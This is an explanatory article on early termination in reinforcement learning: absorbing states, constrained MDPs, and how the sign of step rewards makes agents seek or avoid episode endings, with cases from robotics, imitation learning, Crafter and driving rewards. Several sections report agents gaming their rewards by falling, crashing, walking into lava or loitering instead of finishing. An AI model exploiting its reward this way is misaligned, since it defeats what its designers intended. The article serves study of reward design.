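# Ending training episodes when a constraint is violated, and what this teaches reinforcement-learning agents about being stopped

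## What does it mean to end an episode when a constraint is violated?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number that the designers assign. Training usually proceeds in episodes. The program starts from some initial situation and acts for a while, and then the software resets everything for another attempt. Designers often add a rule, called early termination, that ends the episode at once if something unsafe happens, such as a robot falling over or hitting a wall. The rule is easy to program and needs no special learning algorithm, but it cuts off all later rewards and penalties, so its effect on what the program learns depends on the rest of the reward scheme.

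### A robot that must not fall

A small legged robot must cross a room to a charging station without falling. The program that makes the decisions is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment, including the robot's own motors and joints. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current state (where the robot stands, the angles of its joints, how fast it is moving) and chooses an action, such as how hard to drive each motor. One step later it receives a reward and is in a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the arrangement is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains these standard terms.

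The designers of this robot might give it 10 for reaching the station, −5 for falling and nothing for any other step. The −5 is a termination reward, given once when a violation ends the episode. Designers can also give a step reward at every step while the episode continues. For example, a walking robot may earn reward in proportion to its forward motion, and a robot in a maze may lose 1 for each step before it escapes.

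The agent maximises the sum of the rewards still to come, not the next reward alone. This sum is the return, and it usually includes a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the 10 points for reaching the station are worth 10 if the robot arrives on its next step, 9 if it needs two steps and 8.1 if it needs three.

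The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. Suppose the robot can take a short route over a loose cable or a longer one over clear floor. The short route takes two steps, and the robot has a 30 per cent chance of falling on the first. Its value is 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 9, or 4.8. The longer route takes four steps and carries no risk, so its value is 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. An agent that maximises value takes the longer route. The fall affects its choice only through the −5 and the loss of the 10, because the agent has no separate notion of safety.

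### Why designers stop the attempt

In theory an agent can go on acting forever, but researchers have limited time for their experiments, as Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gymnasium*, a paper on a software library for building training environments. Episodes give the agent many fresh starts, and some tasks divide into them naturally, as plays of a game or trips through a maze. After each episode the software puts a robot, for example, back in a starting position, and the next attempt begins in the same way however the last one ended. A robot that falls therefore gets another try, but rewards from that try don't count towards the return, the sum of rewards that the agent was maximising when it fell.

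One reason to end an episode when a robot falls is that a fallen robot produces poor training data. In *DeepMimic* (2018), simulated characters learn kicks, spins and backflips by imitating recorded motion, and an episode ends as soon as the torso, the head or certain other parts touch the ground. Without that rule, early training data would consist mostly of characters struggling in vain on the floor, and the neural network would use much of its capacity to model those states. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) gives the same reason for resetting simulated rats, fruit flies and stick insects once they stray too far from the movements they are meant to imitate.

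*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) quantifies how much ending episodes at violations can reduce regret, the total reward that an algorithm forgoes while it is still learning. In a deterministic task with a finite number of states S, of which F are forbidden and impossible to leave, the worst-case regret of any algorithm on the full task is at least S/(S − F + 1) times what a suitable algorithm achieves when violations end the episode. For 1,000 states of which 500 are forbidden, the ratio is about 2. This result concerns worst cases in small, idealised problems. Practical reports also find benefits, but their evidence is less precise. *Creating a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robotic Goalkeeper with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that early termination made training faster and the robot's movements more precise, but episodes ended for large tracking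 errors as well as for falls and leg collisions, so the gain is not due to the safety rule alone. Ending episodes early can also reduce exploration. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a maze containing lava, where an agent moving at random sees much less of the maze if touching the lava ends the episode.

Another reason is to protect equipment. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a real robot arm learned to handle objects. The designers ended the episode with zero reward whenever the arm went more than a fixed margin outside the range of positions and rotations that human demonstrators had used. For a task that involved a hook, they also excluded the space beneath the hook, where the arm would have struck metal. A crash in simulation breaks nothing, so the aim there is to train a policy that will be gentle with the hardware later. In *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided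 Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the episode ends for one model of robot hand if a fingertip presses on the table with more than 10 newtons, because the real hand's motors do not give way under an outside push.

Designers also end episodes because they consider a violation final. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) describes a bicycle robot that drives, hops and flips. Its training episodes end if a wheel lands too fast, the motors draw too much power, a joint reaches its limit or the body hits the ground. The engineers rejected a softer form of termination because it might have let the robot learn to recover after a violation. They regarded every violation as an unrecoverable failure that could damage the machine.

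Designers partly choose which violations end an episode. *CMP* (2026) trains a legged robot with an arm. It ends the episode when the robot falls, but only reduces the reward when a joint reaches its limit or a motor reaches full torque. In the bicycle robot's training, reaching either of those limits ends the episode. Falling also needs a numerical definition. For the humanoid in *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), the episode ends when the torso meets something with a force above 1 newton, when the body tilts by more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees), or when its height drops below half a metre.

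Strict limits can also stall learning at the start, when an untrained agent breaks them almost at once. The bicycle robot's engineers therefore began with wide limits and tightened them as the robot improved. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related schedule, in which termination rules apply only after a certain amount of training.

### Termination as a state that the agent never leaves

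Mathematically, ending an episode means entering an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and yields zero reward at every step. If the robot receives rewards of 1, 1 and 1 and then the episode ends, its rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The sum is 3 whether one adds the first three terms or all of them. This convention lets the same formulas cover tasks that end and tasks that do not, and it fixes the value of the terminal state at zero.

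A failure need not end the episode. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans and may run its battery flat while searching. If that happens, the robot loses 3 points, and someone has to rescue it and fully recharge its battery. It then goes back to collecting cans and earning rewards. If the designers had ended the episode when the battery ran flat, the robot would have lost the rewards from all later cans as well as the 3 points.

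The designer can describe the same physical task both ways. In pole-balancing, a cart moves back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. One version gives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, which ends the episode. Another treats the task as endless, resets the pole after each fall, gives a reward of -1 for the fall and discounts future rewards. In both versions the agent does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible, but a fall ends the stream of rewards only in the first.

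Truncation, by contrast, ends an episode for convenience, usually at a time limit, when the task would otherwise have continued. The learning algorithm counts future reward as zero after a termination, but after a truncation it should use its own estimate of the last state's value, which is called bootstrapping.

### Budgets and rules that must never be broken

Researchers usually formalise a safety requirement as a constrained MDP, which gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The robot might incur a cost of 1 whenever it bumps into furniture and 0 otherwise. The agent must maximise its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost within a set limit.

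A budget of this kind limits an average. If the budget is one bump per episode, a robot that crosses the room cleanly nine times out of ten and hits the furniture ten times on the remaining trip meets it exactly. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can stay within its expected budget and still take isolated unsafe actions.

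Some hazards require a limit on cost at every step rather than on average. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. If the glass breaks, the robot's good record with earlier glasses does not undo the damage. Sun and colleagues make the same distinction between "budget" tasks, where some cost is acceptable, and "binary" tasks, where a run is either safe or unsafe.

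A budget of zero amounts to a hard constraint, as *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. Costs in this framework are never negative, so their expected total can be zero only if the agent has no chance of incurring any. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms that fall between a loose budget and an absolute rule. One caps the probability that the agent ever enters an unsafe state during an episode. That probability cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so a budget of 0.01 such steps guarantees at most a 1 per cent chance of a violation. The true chance can be much lower, because a robot that falls once and lies on the floor for fifty steps uses fifty steps of the budget in a single episode.

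Ending the episode at the first violation suits a rule that must never be broken. The software doesn't need to keep a running total of violations, because even one exceeds the limit. Sun and colleagues call the resulting problem, which has no explicit constraint, the early-terminated MDP.

Zhao and colleagues separate methods that keep the agent safe throughout training from methods that aim only for a safe policy once training is over. Early termination by itself belongs to the second group, because the agent has to break the rule before the software can react. The robot arm's designers partly avoided this limitation by setting the safety boundary some way short of the point where damage would occur, so the arm could cross it without harm.

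### When ending beats continuing

Once a violation leads to an absorbing state, the agent's decision about whether to commit one comes down to two numbers. Suppose that the robot in some state s could fall on purpose. It would receive the termination reward, R_end, and then enter a state whose value is zero. Its return would be

R_end + γ × 0 = R_end.

If it does not fall now, it receives the next step's reward and then the discounted value of wherever it lands. Let V_cont(s) be the highest expected return that it can get from s without ending the episode on this step. An optimal agent then ends the episode whenever

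R_end > V_cont(s)

and continues whenever the inequality runs the other way. If the two sides are equal, either choice is optimal.

For the robot in the room, R_end is −5 and the best way of continuing, the longer route, is worth 7.29, so the robot takes that route. If it reached a state where every way of continuing was worth less than −5, its best choice would be to fall. The agent gives no weight to the designers' intention to prohibit falling, because only R_end and the zeros that follow represent that intention in the calculation.

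V_cont(s) accounts for everything the agent could still do, including ending the episode a few steps later if that is best. R_end must include all the reward the agent receives on the violating step, including the ordinary step reward if the software also gives it. The inequality describes an optimal agent, which knows the true values. An agent in training has only estimates of them, so it may choose the worse of walking and falling until those estimates improve.

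Many designers set no separate penalty. In *DeepMimic* and in the goalkeeper's training, an agent that falls gets zero reward for the rest of the episode. R_end is then zero, apart from any reward earned on the step of the fall, and the agent's choice depends on whether the value of continuing is positive or negative.

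## Why does the sign of the step reward decide whether an agent seeks or avoids the end?

An agent receives no further rewards or penalties after an episode ends, so if it is penalized at every step, it can learn to fall or crash to stop the penalties. If it is rewarded at every step, it can learn to put off even the ending that its designers want. The sign of the step reward determines whether that reward pushes the agent toward the end or away from it, but the agent's behavior also depends on the size of the step reward and on what else it could earn.

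### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose that designers add the same number c to the reward at every step. Without discounting, an episode of T steps then returns

new return = old return + cT.

If every episode lasts 100 steps and c is 0.1, every policy gains 10, and the best policy is still the best. The same holds in a task that never ends if the designers discount future rewards, because every policy then gains c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

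If the agent can influence the episode length T, adding a constant c to the reward at every step can change how policies rank, because policies that keep the episode going gain more from a positive c and lose more from a negative one. The length matters because the designers add c only during the episode, and the rewards after it stay at zero. With discounting, adding c at every step ranks the policies exactly as a single penalty of c/(1 − γ) just after the episode ends would. For γ = 0.99, a step reward of 0.1 is equivalent to a penalty of 10 for ending the episode, and a step reward of −0.1 is equivalent to a bonus of 10.

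A theorem from 1999 describes which extra rewards designers can add without changing the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the theorem's classical form covers discounted tasks that continue forever. The theorem allows extra rewards of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. A constant reward fits this form if Φ is the same in every state. But in a task with episodes, the amount the formula leaves over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions, and designers usually ensure this by setting Φ to zero in terminal states. A constant reward leaves over an amount that depends on when the episode ends, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

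### A goal, a crash and a time limit

Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 5 by reaching a goal 80 steps away. It can also crash on its next step, which gives −1 and ends the episode. If it does neither, the episode stops after 1,000 steps. The robot also receives the step reward on every step, including the last, and rewards are not discounted.

| Step reward | Reach the goal | Crash at once | Loiter until the limit | Best choice |
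|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −3 | −1.1 | −100 | Crash |
| 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 | Reach the goal |
| +0.1 | 13 | −0.9 | 100 | Loiter |

With a step reward of −0.1, the step rewards on the walk to the goal add up to −8 and reaching the goal adds 5, so crashing gives a higher return. With +0.1, the robot does best by avoiding both the crash and the goal. Discounting at γ = 0.99 changes the totals but none of the three choices.

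The goal is the best choice only if the step reward lies between about −0.076 and +0.005. The range is much narrower on the positive side because loitering lasts so much longer than the walk. A bonus of 0.01 per step, one five-hundredth of what the goal is worth, is enough to make the robot loiter. A small cost per step is therefore compatible with good behaviour, and designers often use one to make an agent hurry. (A harsher penalty for crashing would also widen the range on the negative side.)

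Even inside this range, an agent in training may settle on crashing before it ever finds the goal. With a step reward of −0.05, the goal route returns 1 and the crash returns −1.05. But an agent that has never reached the goal can only compare crashing with wandering, which can return as little as −50.

If every episode lasted 1,000 steps, the step reward would not affect the agent's choice. A robot that had crashed would lie still until the end, a successful one would wait at the goal, and both would keep receiving the step reward. Each of the three returns would include the same 1,000 step rewards, so the goal would be the best choice at any step reward.

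Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, use "termination bias" for the tendency to end episodes early and "survival bias" for the tendency to prolong them. Designers sometimes want agents to prolong episodes. *HuMBLE* (2026), on robot locomotion, for example, includes a constant positive reward at each step to discourage early termination.

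### Imitation learning with a built-in bonus or cost

The bias is easy to overlook when an algorithm sets the rewards. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert while a second neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The discriminator outputs D, the estimated probability that an action in a given state came from the expert. The agent's reward rises as its actions become more like the expert's. The best-known algorithm of this kind, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), usually computes the reward as −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or as log D, which is never positive.

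Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these algorithms also give absorbing states a reward of zero, often unintentionally. The reward formula therefore favours either long or short episodes, whatever the expert did.

They illustrated this with a three-state task. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A looping agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. The expert never goes back, so D for that move is 0. With the positive formula and logarithms to base 10, the rewards are about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. For γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77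 and the loop 1.06. The agent earns more by looping even though the discriminator correctly identifies the move back as one the expert never makes.

Kostrikov and colleagues then tested how well an agent could do with a positive reward and no imitation. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. They fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent received the same positive reward at each step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation algorithm has learned anything from its demonstrations.

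The same formula failed when speed mattered. In one task a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, and in a second it had to push one block next to another. With the positive reward and no special treatment of absorbing states, the agent completely failed to reproduce the behaviour shown in 600 human demonstrations.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, turned the three-state example into a pair of diagnostic tests. The agent can alternate between two states for up to 10 steps or move to a third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the agent should keep going. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so it should leave as soon as it can. They compared three published implementations of GAIL, training each on optimal demonstrations 15 times from different random starting points. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than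 random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. Although all three were nominally the same algorithm, two were biased towards continuing the episode and one towards ending it.

Freire and colleagues also tested an algorithm that learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. On these tasks, some training runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance. The clips were equally long and every step had the same true reward, so the comparisons could not show whether that reward was positive or negative. The learned reward therefore kept the sign set by its random starting values.

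This gap also arises outside three-state tasks. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that adding a constant to the action scores learned from preferences can leave the likelihood of those preferences unchanged. The preferences then cannot determine the constant, even though the constant affects which policy is best in a task of variable length. The paper's remedy is to add steps to the training data in which the absorbing state leads back to itself with zero reward, which gives the learned scores a fixed zero point. The paper also suggests that researchers may have made all their tasks equally long partly because the method performed poorly without such steps.

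A learned reward function can also make an agent loiter by rewarding it for being close to success. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent trained in a 2018 study to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent has to cross a ladder and fetch a key to complete the level, which ends the game. The learned reward function gave the agent reward at the top of the ladder because that position was close to success. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely, as the robot in the example above does with a step reward of +0.1.

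### Giving the end a reward of its own

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by learning a reward for the absorbing state instead of assuming it is worth zero. They added a marker to the state description that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and trained the discriminator on the absorbing state along with all the others. The absorbing state earns the agent a high reward if it appears mainly in the expert's data, as when only the expert finishes the task, and a low reward if it appears mainly in the agent's data, as when only the agent falls. The agent receives this reward at every step after the ending, so it can offset what the agent would have gained or lost by continuing. With this change, the simulated arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

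Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) used a different reward design in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, partly to avoid survival bias. Their discriminator scored whole episodes, and the agent received a reward only on the last step, so a longer episode did not accumulate more reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues' repair works less well if an episode can end in either success or failure. Jena and colleagues argued that it treats all endings alike, because the same absorbing state follows each one. They compared several reward formulas in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-shaped worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode can end early only if the agent reaches the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, and the agent succeeds only if it has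 already opened the red one. In DistShift, reaching either the goal or lava ends the episode. The percentages below are success rates over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: −log(1 − D) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative: log D | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Negative, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
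| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Neutral: log D − log(1 − D) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

Agents with positive rewards almost never completed a task, and their episodes ran to the time limit. Jena and colleagues also showed that this can happen with a perfect discriminator. Suppose it gives a reward of R for each action the expert would take and nothing for any other. On the last step before the goal, finishing yields R once. Alternating between a wrong action and a right one yields γR + γ³R + …, which is more than R whenever γ exceeds about 0.62, and in practice γ is usually close to 1.

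Testing only in Empty would have made the negative formula look sound, because the agent there can stop its losses only by reaching the goal. With D fixed at 0.5, it lost the same amount at every step and learned nothing from the expert, yet it succeeded every time because termination bias served the designers' aim. In RedBlueDoors, the same constant loss produced no successes, since the agent could end the episode sooner by going straight to the blue door. In GoToDoor, it tended to open the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. (The paper's text gives a success rate of 25 per cent here, but its table gives 38 per cent.)

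Training the discriminator removed much of this bias, as the difference between the second and third rows indicates. The neutral reward did better still, because it can be positive or negative. A wrong action therefore cancels what the agent gained from a right one, and the agent gains nothing by looping. But the neutral reward's advantage over the trained negative reward is as small as 4 percentage points in GoToDoor, and three training runs are too few to establish a difference of that size. The low scores for the learned absorbing-state reward come from Jena and colleagues' own version of that method, which used a different learning algorithm from the original.

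An earlier algorithm called AIRL had already used the neutral formula, and Kostrikov and colleagues had criticised it there. Early in training, a discriminator can easily tell a clumsy agent from an expert, so most of the rewards are negative and the agent learns to end episodes quickly. Jena and colleagues' proof that the formula avoids both biases assumes a discriminator that is always right about the expert, and none of their five tasks required the agent simply to stay alive. Their results support the neutral reward for tasks with a goal, but Kostrikov and colleagues' objection still applies to tasks like keeping a walking robot from falling.

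Practitioners still commonly choose the sign to suit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes survival bias in robot manipulation, where agents with positive learned rewards never complete the task because completing it ends the episode. The remedy is to subtract the largest possible reward from every reward, which makes them all negative. This works when success is the only way an episode ends. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the subtraction could give the agent a reason to drop the object.

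### Undervaluing every ending on purpose

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, started from the observation that many users of reinforcement learning will get the sign wrong. His method changes the learning rule and leaves the rewards alone. In temporal-difference learning, the agent moves its estimate of a state's value towards a target, normally

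r + γV(s′),

where r is the reward just received and V(s′) the estimated value of the next state. If the episode ends, standard software drops the second term, so a failure can look attractive when rewards are mostly negative. Kobayashi kept the second term and subtracted a correction U that is never negative:

r + γV(s′) − U.

An ending then always looks somewhat worse than continuing would have. The correction shrinks when the agent's situation is steady, meaning the last two states have similar estimated values and the latest reward, repeated forever, would add up to about the same amount. With his settings and γ = 0.99, U is roughly an eighth of the sum of those two differences.

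He tested this on a simulated double pendulum that the agent had to balance. With the original, positive rewards and a value of zero at the end, two learning algorithms reached average returns of about 5,500 and 8,660. He then subtracted 10 from every reward, which made them all negative. Measured on the original scale, both returns dropped to about 36, because the agents had learned to let the pendulum fall. With the correction, they reached about 6,020 and 8,130. Each average covers 12 training runs.

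An experiment with a real robot had a similar result. The robot hung from a bar and had to swing in a coordinated way. Its rewards were always negative, and the episode ended if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the end of the episode was given a value of zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. Only the agents trained with the correction learned to swing, though Kobayashi ran just three trials per method.

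Adding an offset to the rewards can change the best policy when the agent can end the episode and the end is worth zero. Kobayashi, citing the 1999 theorem, wrote that an offset should leave the best policy unchanged. But once every reward is negative, letting the pendulum fall may be the best policy for the rewards as given. If so, the agents that dropped it were not making a mistake, and the correction helped by changing the problem to one closer to what the designer wanted.

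The method undervalues successful endings as well as failures, so an agent that has reached its goal may keep looking for something better. Kobayashi accepted this as the less harmful error. But with one of his two algorithms, treating an ending like any other step gave higher average returns than the method did on all four of his tasks with rare rewards or complex motion.

An agent can also overvalue failure when it has no step reward. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) examines agents that learn to reach a goal by estimating which states are likely to follow each action. Failure removes the later states that the agent would otherwise have visited. A method that compares only visited states doesn't account for this loss, so it makes risky actions look better than they are. Correcting for the share of future states lost to failure improved survival and success in navigation and locomotion tasks.

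### When the rewards run out

The total reward still to come can change sign during an episode. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. It also earns 0.1 for each point of health it recovers and −0.1 for each point it loses. Early in an episode, the achievements far outweigh the health rewards. Once the agent has completed most of them, little remains except changes in health, and an agent in full health must lose health before it can regain any. With discounting, the earlier loss counts for slightly more than the later gain, so the total is negative.

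An agent dying of hunger or thirst loses 0.1 reward for every point of health it loses, while walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty. In 10,000 test episodes, 69 per cent ended in lava. The share was 78 per cent when the agent had collected the diamond and 64 per cent when it had not. Just before the agent entered the lava, its estimate of future reward was negative in 72 per cent of cases, and its food, water or energy was nearly exhausted in 99 per cent.

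These figures fit the rule that an agent ends the episode when continuing is worth less than ending. They don't prove that every such death was a choice. In the other 28 per cent of cases the estimate was not negative, and some agents may have walked into the lava by accident. Naderi and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for dying. This agent stopped ending its episodes this way, and it collected the diamond and ate a ripe plant, another difficult achievement, much more often. The original agent had therefore been avoiding small losses and also giving up rewards it could have learned to earn.

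## Where have trained agents sought or avoided the end in practice?

Simulated walking robots have learned to fall forward when the reward for staying upright was too small, and to stand still when it was too large. In a video game, an agent learned to die on purpose because dying let it score more points. For self-driving cars, the evidence is about reward functions, several of which give a higher return for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked. Few researchers have reported changing only the reward and then measuring how often agents end their episodes.

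### Survival bonuses for walking robots

A survival bonus is a positive reward that a walking agent receives at each step until it falls. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged figure. The agent also gained reward for moving forward and lost some for effort, unnecessary collisions and bending its joints close to their limits. An episode ended when the figure fell or after 1,000 steps. The researchers trained ten agents with each bonus and excluded the bonus from the test scores so that a large bonus could not inflate them.

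Agents with the standard bonus of 1 scored far better than the others. With no bonus they tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 they balanced on the spot and never took a step. The paper reports measured scores, but it describes the two failures without counting how often they occurred.

Standing still fits the survival bias described earlier. An agent that keeps its balance for a whole episode collects 5,000 points, at 5 points a step, and trying to walk risks the points it has yet to collect. Falling forward is harder to classify, because it produces a brief burst of forward speed that earns reward, so the agent may not be trying to escape a penalty. Reda and colleagues' explanation is that without the bonus a basic gait is too hard to discover. They caution that they used one learning algorithm and fairly simple simulated bodies.

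Agents also got stuck standing still more easily when they chose target angles for their joints instead of torques, because one fixed set of angles can hold the body up and collect the bonus. The problem was worst in Walker2D. Reda and colleagues dealt with it by first training the agent from a wider range of starting poses.

Agents can also stand still because the penalty for doing so is too small. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects entries to a competition in which a simulated skeleton had to move at a requested velocity. One team found that its agents settled for standing still, so it multiplied the penalty for moving at the wrong velocity by 8 and capped it at 12. A step at the right velocity was worth 10 points, so an agent standing still could now lose up to 2 points a step. The team also added several other penalties and did not report the effect of each change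 separately.

### A floor under the reward of legged robots

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once. They released their code as legged_gym. Their reward function has nine terms. Two reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, six penalise such things as bouncing, jerky movement and collisions, and one can be positive or negative depending on how long the robot's steps are. An episode ends if the robot's body touches something, or after 20 seconds.

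This reward could teach a robot to fall or to stand still. A robot that follows both commands perfectly earns 1.5 per second of simulated time. The penalty for vertical movement alone cancels that if the body moves up or down at about 0.6 metres per second, so a flailing robot can lose reward on every step, and falling would stop the losses. A robot that stands still when commanded to walk straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second still earns 37 per cent of the reward for speed and all of the reward for turning, or about 0.87 per second in total. These figures follow from the reward formula, and Rudin and colleagues do not report that their robots fell on purpose or stood still instead of walking.

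A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *Train Custom Robot Dog with RL Locomotio*, describes training in which the agent seemed to seek the end of each episode. The user had adapted an example from Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot-learning software, to a home-made robot dog. During training, the reward rose from a very low value to about zero, while the average episode shrank from very long to almost nothing. The robot moved its legs so wildly that it touched the ground and reset at once. The post does not establish the cause. An agent that ended episodes to escape step penalties would produce both trends, but so would a robot that fell for some other reason, such as an error in its simulated body, because shorter episodes collect fewer penalties.

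Some designers remove the incentive to fall by replacing any negative total reward for a step with zero. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework that keeps most of legged_gym's conventions, has a setting for this called only_positive_rewards, which is on by default according to its *legged robot config*. Rudin and colleagues' paper does not mention this rule. *SafeExplorer* (2026) also keeps each step's reward from going below zero in its task for the Go1, a four-legged robot.

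Because the floor stops the reward for any step from going below zero, continuing can never be worth less than zero. A fall in the Go1 task yields exactly zero, so the agent cannot gain by falling. However, once the total for a step is negative before the floor is applied, another collision doesn't reduce the reward, and a slightly bad step earns the same as a terrible one. If every behaviour the agent has tried earns zero, it also has no reason to prefer staying up. Designers who want to penalise falling must subtract the penalty after applying the floor, or the floor will erase it. The Go1 task has an optional penalty for termination, but it is set to zero in the main experiments.

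Limiting negative rewards can improve training for reasons unrelated to how episodes end. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) capped a penalty for speed in two tasks, balancing a two-link robot called Pendubot and steadying a Franka robot arm. The cap restored much of the performance where the uncapped reward had failed, and it reduced the error in the agent's value estimates. Better training with a cap is therefore not enough to show that agents had been falling to escape penalties. A researcher would also have to compare episode lengths with and without the cap.

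*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), which trains a legged robot to cross difficult terrain, describes the opposite problem, in which the robot avoids risky attempts. When the robot earned reward only for matching a commanded velocity, it hesitated and never crossed. A contact of more than 1 newton on its torso normally ends the episode, so the robot would lose all later reward if an attempt failed. This probably contributed to the hesitation, though the velocity reward alone may have been too weak to make the robot cross. Some of the training environments do not end on impact, and the network that estimates values receives a flag showing which rule applies.

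An agent can also exploit an ending whose timing it cannot change. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewards a robot for being at a target position, but only near the end of a fixed-length episode. The paper warns that the robot can learn to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. In simulation, the episode resets before the resulting fall has any consequences, but a real robot would crash.

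### Driving rewards that tolerate crashes

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined reward functions from 19 publications, ten of them in detail. It calculated the return for three cases: a car that reaches its destination, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking place. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the drive that crashed a higher return than staying parked.

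One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent earns 1 point for each metre of progress and a little for gaining speed. It loses 2 points for moving entirely into the other lane and 0.00002 for wrecking the car. On a one-kilometre trip, the agent scores 1,003 if it succeeds, 501 if it crashes halfway and 0 if it stays parked.

An agent with this reward has no incentive to crash, because it would lose the points for the rest of the trip. Those lost points are almost the whole deterrent, so the deterrent weakens as the car nears its destination. The agent loses 502 points if it crashes 500 metres from the end, but only 12 if it crashes 10 metres from the end.

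For the two reward functions that ranked staying parked above crashing, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking are worth the same when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return of each drive. One of these functions is for crossing a junction. The car loses 0.01 every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing returns 0.8 and a crash halfway returns −10.1. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit gets −1. The equation gives a p of about 0.835, or five successful crossings for every crash. Since a crossing is only about 20 metres long, the car could crash once every 0.11 kilometres and still do as well as a parked one.

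The step penalty is part of the reason, because a waiting car keeps receiving it until time runs out. The designers used a 60-second limit at junctions where the view was blocked. If the other returns stayed the same, a car that waited out the limit there would lose 3 points instead of 1, and fewer than two successful crossings per crash would be enough to justify driving.

Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving and parking score equally when the car crashes about once per kilometre. Knox and colleagues compared this rate with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, made by multiplying that age group's crash risk by 37. Even under this function, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as those drivers before parking became the better choice. Knox and colleagues print a return of −516 for the crash, but their formula gives about −2,342, and their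 result follows from that figure. One of the nine functions was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

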